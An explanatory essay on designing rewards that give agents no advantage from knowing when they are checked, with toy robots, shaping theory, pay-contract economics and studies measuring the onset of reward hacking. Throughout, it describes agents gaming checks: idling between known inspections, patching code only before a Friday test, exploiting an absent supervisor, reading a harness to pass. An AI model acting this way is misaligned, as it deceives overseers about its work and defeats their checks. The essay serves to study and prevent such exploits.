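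An agent that can't read the scoring code may also draw the wrong conclusion about it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents spent days trying to work out how an automated scorer operated and believed it made a check that it didn't.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same model to write kernels, one with the original KernelBench timer and the other with a timer that waits for every stream. If extra streams became common only in the first copy's kernels, the false speedups would be the likely cause. If they became equally common in both, the model might just be using them as good programming practice.

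That comparison would test whether rewards encourage a known exploit. To test whether a model can discover a schedule, researchers could keep the schedule secret, as in the proposed game based on the parcel robot. For example, the harness could time every third run and check the answers only on the other two, then switch to timing every fourth run in further training.

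## Designing rewards that give no advantage to timing

The kernel developers fixed their harnesses after exploits appeared, and new exploits often followed. A designer can also look for a reward rule that gives the agent no extra reward for knowing the schedule. A better clock or a longer memory would then not change the agent's best behaviour.

### Inspecting at random

The parcel robot loses 1 for each step of work and gets 10 if it is working when the inspector comes. With an inspection on every fifth step, it earns most by working on that step alone. Suppose instead that the inspector has a one-in-five chance of coming at every step, regardless of when he last came. Working then earns an average of 10 × 1/5 − 1 = 1 per step and idling earns 0, so the robot does best by working all the time. Remembering past inspections doesn't help, because they carry no information about the next one.

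The inspections must be independent of one another. An owner who wants to keep the number of inspections fixed might choose one random step in each block of five. If the robot knows where the blocks begin, it can work until the inspector comes and idle for the rest of the block. The inspector is equally likely to come on any of the five steps, so the robot works for three steps on average and earns 10 − 3 = 7 per block. It has no reason to idle before the inspection, because the chance of an inspection rises with each step that passes without one, from one in five on the first step to certainty on the fifth.

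Varying the interval can leak information too. Suppose the inspector waits between three and seven steps after each visit, with every length equally likely. The robot can idle for two steps after each payment and then work until the inspector returns. On average, it again works for three steps and earns 7 per visit. It needs to remember only its last two rewards to do this.

| Inspection rule | Robot's best behaviour | Average pay per five steps | Average steps worked |
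|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth step | Work only on that step | 9 | 1 |
| Three to seven steps after the last visit | Idle for two steps after each visit | 7 | 3 |
| One random step in each block of five | Work until the inspector comes | 7 | 3 |
| One-in-five chance at every step | Always work | 5 | 5 |

Longer blocks reveal less about when inspections will occur. For example, if the owner spreads 20 inspections at random over 100 steps, a robot that stops working after the twentieth will idle for only about four steps on average. This schedule may suit an owner who has a fixed budget for inspections and can accept a small loss of work.

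Independent inspections make the reward much noisier. Under the regular schedule, a robot that always works earns exactly 5 per five-step cycle. With independent inspections, it still averages 5 over five steps, but the standard deviation is about 9, and in about a third of five-step stretches the inspector never comes and the robot loses 5.

Noise in the reward slows learning. Each step of work now earns either 9 or −1, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. The robot would need about 64 steps of work before its average was two standard errors above zero, a common rough test for ruling out chance. Under the regular schedule, one cycle of five steps would be enough. If the owner inspected one step in 50 and raised the payment to 100, the average would stay the same, but the robot would need 784 steps. The owner could avoid the noise by inspecting every step and paying 2 each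 time, but that would take five times as many inspections as checking one step in five.

The reward must also be large enough. With a reward of 10, the chance of inspection has to be above one in ten, or the robot will score higher by never working.

Randomness gives no protection if the agent can see the inspector before it acts. The parcel robot could then work only when he was there and earn an average of 9 per five steps, the same as under the regular schedule. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used a small gridworld with this weakness in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden cell, and the agent is penalized for using it only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The designers want the agent to avoid the cell in every episode, but an ordinary learner exploited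 the supervisor's absence. A coding agent might likewise find the program that draws the inspection times, or the seed number that program starts from, and work out the times in advance.

### Extra reward for progress

When the main reward is rare or noisy, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. These additions can create timing exploits. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle with a goal worth 100 points at the end of a short road. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting or time limit, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. In a real case from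 1998, also quoted in the slides, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

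F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the bicycle's road, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. The agent would still earn an extra 3 points for riding forward, but it would now lose an extra 3 for riding back. It would lose 2 points in total for a step forward and a step back, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the extra rewards, discounted to the start, are

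γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they disappear. Over N steps, the total is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's actions can't change it because it depends only on where the agent started.

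The agent also gains nothing by delaying. If γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10, then stays there, the move earns an extra 9. Each later step in that state earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these losses, discounted to the time of the move, add up to −9. The total is 0 whether the agent moves immediately or after a hundred steps.

The extra reward changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the analysis to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

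A drawback of this guarantee is that shaping also preserves bad incentives. If the parcel robot's owner kept the regular inspection schedule and added a potential, working one step in five would still be the robot's best policy. Potential-based shaping helps an agent learn without giving it a new exploit, but the designer has to fix any exploit in the original reward separately.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way. An agent that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial action values already include the potential, so the designer has in effect given the agent a better first guess at those values.

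### What changes when the episode ends

In a finite episode, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the problem with an agent that starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can end its episode at either of two goals. One goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, the first goal yields 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 and the second yields 990, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward. It does so at any discount factor above about 0.1.

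Grześ's solution is to treat the potential of the final state as 0, whatever its usual value. The extra reward for the last move is then −Φ(s_N₋₁), which cancels the potential built up over the earlier moves, so the total is again −Φ(s₀). He had earlier proposed giving no extra reward for the last move, but that fails because the same difference in potential could occur one move before the end.

The correction also applies when a time limit ends the episode, because whatever state the agent is in at that point becomes a final state. Suppose a designer uses the height of a walking robot's body as the potential. Without the correction, the robot could gain by jumping just before the cut-off, much as Hopper gained by throwing itself forward. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) also note, in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, that a finite training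 horizon introduces a bias with this kind of shaping.

But the correction creates a new hidden deadline for an agent that can't see the time. The same move from the same state earns its usual extra reward on most steps but incurs a large deduction on the last one. The agent's best policy doesn't change, but its estimates become noisier unless its observations include the time remaining.

If the time limit exists only for convenience and the agent bootstraps there, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the designer should instead keep the state's usual potential. Setting it to 0 would deduct reward for an ending that the agent's estimate doesn't include.

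### Paying the same for the same work

Economists have studied a similar problem in people's pay. Suppose the parcel robot's owner drops the inspections and pays 30 at the end of a 25-step day if the robot has sorted at least 20 parcels. The robot can sort one parcel per step, and each step of work still costs 1. It will sort 20 parcels and idle for the last five steps. If a breakdown stops it for the first six steps, it can sort at most 19 and will idle for the rest of the day. If the owner instead pays 2 for each parcel, every step of work earns 1 more than it costs, so the robot keeps working after the twentieth parcel and after the breakdown.

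Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved that under certain conditions the best contract is linear, like the payment per parcel. Their model keeps an account for each kind of event, such as parcels sorted and parcels damaged, and the best pay has the form

pay = fixed amount + b₁ × (first account) + b₂ × (second account) + …

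The worker's pay depends on how often each event occurred, not on when or in what order. Part of the proposed explanation is that many strategies are open to the worker, who can watch the accounts and exploit a complicated formula.

The proof assumes that the worker has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that their wealth doesn't affect how much a given gamble bothers them. In the continuous-time version, the worker controls the average rate at which each account grows, while small, frequent random changes push the account up or down. Edmans, an economist who later extended the model, also lists normally distributed noise and a monetary cost of effort among its conditions. His version works without several of these conditions, but its contract is linear only if effort has a monetary cost. If effort instead reduces the worker's satisfaction by a proportion, the logarithm of pay should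 be linear in output, so each extra unit of output raises pay by the same percentage.

Holmstrom (2018), in lecture slides on incentives, contrasts linear pay with a scheme from the economist James Mirrlees that punishes very rare failures very severely. This scheme can come close to the ideal contract if the employer sees only a single final result. Holmstrom notes that it invites gaming over time. A worker who can follow the running total could stop working once it was safely above the level that brings punishment.

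The theorem doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning because it is about the best balance between motivating people and exposing them to risk, whereas most learning agents maximise average return regardless of risk. But it's still true that if a parcel always earns the same amount, the agent has no reason to prefer one moment for sorting it over another.

To remove the advantage of timing, the owner has to value each step of work equally, or choose the inspected steps so that the robot expects the same value from work on every step. Adding up the rewards is not enough. The inspector who comes on every fifth step also gives rewards that add up, but he values work at 10 on that step and 0 on the other four.

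In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied how salespeople at a leading business software vendor responded to pay that depended on the calendar. Their commission rate rose as they sold more, and they timed deals to earn more, accepting significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them. Larkin estimates that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

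In a simplified example, a salesperson earns 2 percent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 percent on anything above it. Two deals of $1 million bring $40,000 in commission if they close in separate quarters and $120,000 if they close in the same one. If the salesperson offers the second customer a 20 percent discount to sign early, the commission is still $100,000. Compared with closing the deals in separate quarters at full price, the vendor loses $200,000 in revenue and pays $60,000 more in commission. With a flat rate of 4 percent, the two full-price deals would bring $80,000 whenever they closed, and the discount would cost the salesperson $8,000.

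A hospital would face a similar incentive if an insurer paid it a lump sum once a patient had stayed for a set number of days. If a patient was ready to leave just before the threshold, the hospital would gain by keeping them until they reached it. In both cases people know the payment rule, so Larkin's study is evidence that people exploit timing, but it doesn't test whether they could infer a hidden rule.

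### A coding agent scored once a week

Designers have several other ways to reduce timing exploits, and each has a different cost:

| Choice | What it can remove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the agent the time | Errors caused by a deadline it can't see | Makes a known schedule easier to exploit |
| Shorten the optimisation horizon | Exploits that need preparation | Useful preparation needs another source of reward |
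| Grade after the consequences | Work that only looks good at first | Slow feedback |
| Reward steps as well as outcomes | Long stretches without useful feedback | More judgements that an agent can exploit |

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's software, and a new fault appears every Monday morning. The agent can patch it in one day, which keeps the software working until the weekend, or spend three days on a repair that lasts. It earns 1 point for each day it spends on new features. A harness runs the tests on Friday evening and awards 5 points if the software works.

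The company considers two changes. It could replace the Friday test with random checks, so that each evening has a one-in-five chance of a test worth 5 points. It could also add a later check, which awards 5 points if the fault hasn't returned after a month. These are the agent's average points for each week's work:

| Behaviour | Evenings the software works | Friday check | Random checks | Friday and later checks | Random and later checks |
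|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on Friday | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Patch on Monday | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Repair from Monday | 3 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Repair from Wednesday | 1 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Patch on Monday, then repair | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 11 |

With only a Friday check, patching earns more than repairing, and the agent has no reason to patch before Friday. Random checks encourage it to patch on Monday, but not to repair the fault. Adding a later check to the Friday one makes a repair worthwhile, but the agent can leave the software broken until Friday. Patching at once and then repairing, which is what the company wants, earns the most points only when random and later checks are combined.

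Showing the agent the date would not change any of these totals. It could help the agent estimate them more accurately, as it did for Pardo and colleagues' agents, but under the Friday check it would also make waiting until Friday easier.

A shorter horizon has mixed effects. Suppose training credits each day's work only with that day's reward. Under the Friday check, a day of repair on Monday earns nothing and a day of feature work earns 1 point, so the agent never starts the repair. On Friday it still patches the fault for 5 points, because that exploit fits within a day. MONA-style approval could make the repair worthwhile, but only if the overseer recognised the repair's value in advance.

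A one-day horizon also cancels the effect of the later check, because its points arrive a month after the work. The developers could withhold the reward for the original work until they knew the check's result, as RLHS waits for a purchase's outcome before collecting a rating. But future events would then influence the training again, which MONA tries to prevent. Designers therefore have to decide whether they worry more about an agent that prepares a later exploit or one that ignores later harm.

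Later grading is also slow. By the time the result arrives, the agent has worked for another 20 days, and it may be hard to tell which change brought the fault back. The check is also a deadline. If it always came after exactly a month, a patch that lasted a month and a day would pass, so the date of the check should vary unpredictably too.

Rewards for individual steps give faster feedback. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on language-model agents that carry out long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that a single reward or pass mark becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. Researchers increasingly respond by scoring individual steps. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that training and evaluation scores may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress. For example, if both rewarded frequent changes to the code, an agent that made many useless changes would score well on both.

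If the step reward gave the coding agent a point whenever a failing test passed, the agent could break working code and fix it again for more points. Using the number of passing tests as a potential would solve this, because the agent would lose as many points when a test started failing as it gained when the test passed again. The developers would have to set the potential to 0 at the end of each episode. The potential would make it easier for the agent to learn which changes help, but it wouldn't change the ranking in the table, so the company would still need the random and later checks.

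### Moving the schedule

A designer who suspects a timing exploit can change the schedule and see how the agent responds. Suppose the company moves the coding agent's check from Friday to Wednesday without announcing it, freezes the model's weights and blocks access to the harness. An agent that keeps the software working all week will pass as before. An agent with a fixed habit of patching on Friday will keep failing. An agent that can infer the schedule from its scores will fail at first and then start patching on Wednesday.

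If the developers forgot to block access to the harness, an agent could read the new date, pass the first Wednesday check and look just like an honest agent. Unannounced checks on random evenings would distinguish the two. An agent that always patches on Wednesday has working software on only three evenings in five, so its chance of passing ten independent random checks is under 1 percent.

Varying the interval helps show what the agent is tracking. If checks always come on Friday, an agent that follows the calendar behaves the same as one that counts five working days from the last check. After a single check on a Wednesday, the agent following the calendar would patch that Friday, while the one counting days would wait until the next Wednesday.

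Extending the episode reveals exploits that occur at its end, such as Hopper's fall. The coding agent's developers could keep the software running for several weeks after the last scored Friday and count the faults that return. In each test, they should also apply the same change to an agent trained with random checks. If both agents' performance fell by a similar amount, the new schedule might just have made the work harder.

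Opryshko and colleagues built a task that would suit such a test. They gave a simulated robot arm a hidden bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames, and they measured its intended performance without the bonus. The ordinary learner exploited the bonus, but the arm could collect it without counting frames by staying in the region until it arrived. If the experimenters raised the requirement to 30 frames, an arm that stayed in the region would still get the bonus, while one that had learned to leave after 15 frames would miss it.

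### Measuring when an exploit begins

Schedule tests examine an agent at one moment. Developers can find out when an exploit emerges during training by tracking the difference between the proxy reward and a cleaner measure that the agent isn't trained on. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with a language model whose answers another model judged. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The proxy reward included this bonus, and the clean reward left it out.

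They tracked two quantities at each training step: the average gap between the two rewards, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which both, after smoothing, passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common onset. Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. Some of these estimates are much more precise than others. In one run, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

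The exploit usually began later when, early in training, answers with the rewarded feature were less likely to be good. One explanation is that training on good answers also strengthens whatever features they happen to share. A timing exploit might develop the same way. If a coding agent often completed its best work just before the Friday check, training could strengthen the habit of finishing late even before the agent gained anything from the delay itself.

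None of the planted features involved timing, but the measurements would be easy to adapt. The proxy would be the coding agent's pass rate on Fridays, and the clean measure would be its pass rate on random evenings. The developers would also record how often the agent left a fault unfixed until Friday. An agent that always waited would pass every Friday check but only a fifth of the random ones, a gap of 80 percentage points. The developers would have to keep the random checks out of the reward. Training on them would discourage the exploit, but they would no longer be an independent measure.

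Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the onset from training records that omitted the clean reward. Their best version compared answers from early and late in training, and its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the exploit in three of the six runs. Comparison over time would probably matter even more for a timing exploit, because a patch made on Friday looks normal unless it is compared with the agent's behavior on Mondays, when it never makes one.

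Developers may be able to estimate when reward hacking will begin before an expensive training run. Deng and colleagues define its onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the reward. They fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11 percent. An estimate from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 24 percent. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. The chosen orders delayed the onset by 97 percent on average compared with four ordinary ones, so developers could train for almost twice as long before reaching it. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives.

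These experiments used loopholes in coding tests, and a simulator fitted to one kind of exploit may not predict another. The definition of onset also suits forecasting better than early warning, because half of the attempts are already exploits by that point.

Opryshko and colleagues instead try to block an exploit before the agent learns from it. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's existing estimates of reward and value. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the method discards that experience. In the gridworld with the absent supervisor, crossing the forbidden cell without a penalty made that copy more likely to cross it again. This was still bad according to the existing estimates, so the method discarded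 the experience.

This works only if the agent's estimates are good from the start. In the gridworlds, the researchers first trained the agent in a version without the exploit, where the supervisor was always present. The parcel robot's owner could do the same by having the inspector attend every step at first and give a reward of 2 each time. When inspections became less frequent, the robot's initial estimates would then assign value to work on every step. But the method would also have to treat unrewarded work as still worth doing, and a robot that kept updating its estimates from the new rewards could gradually learn the inspection schedule.
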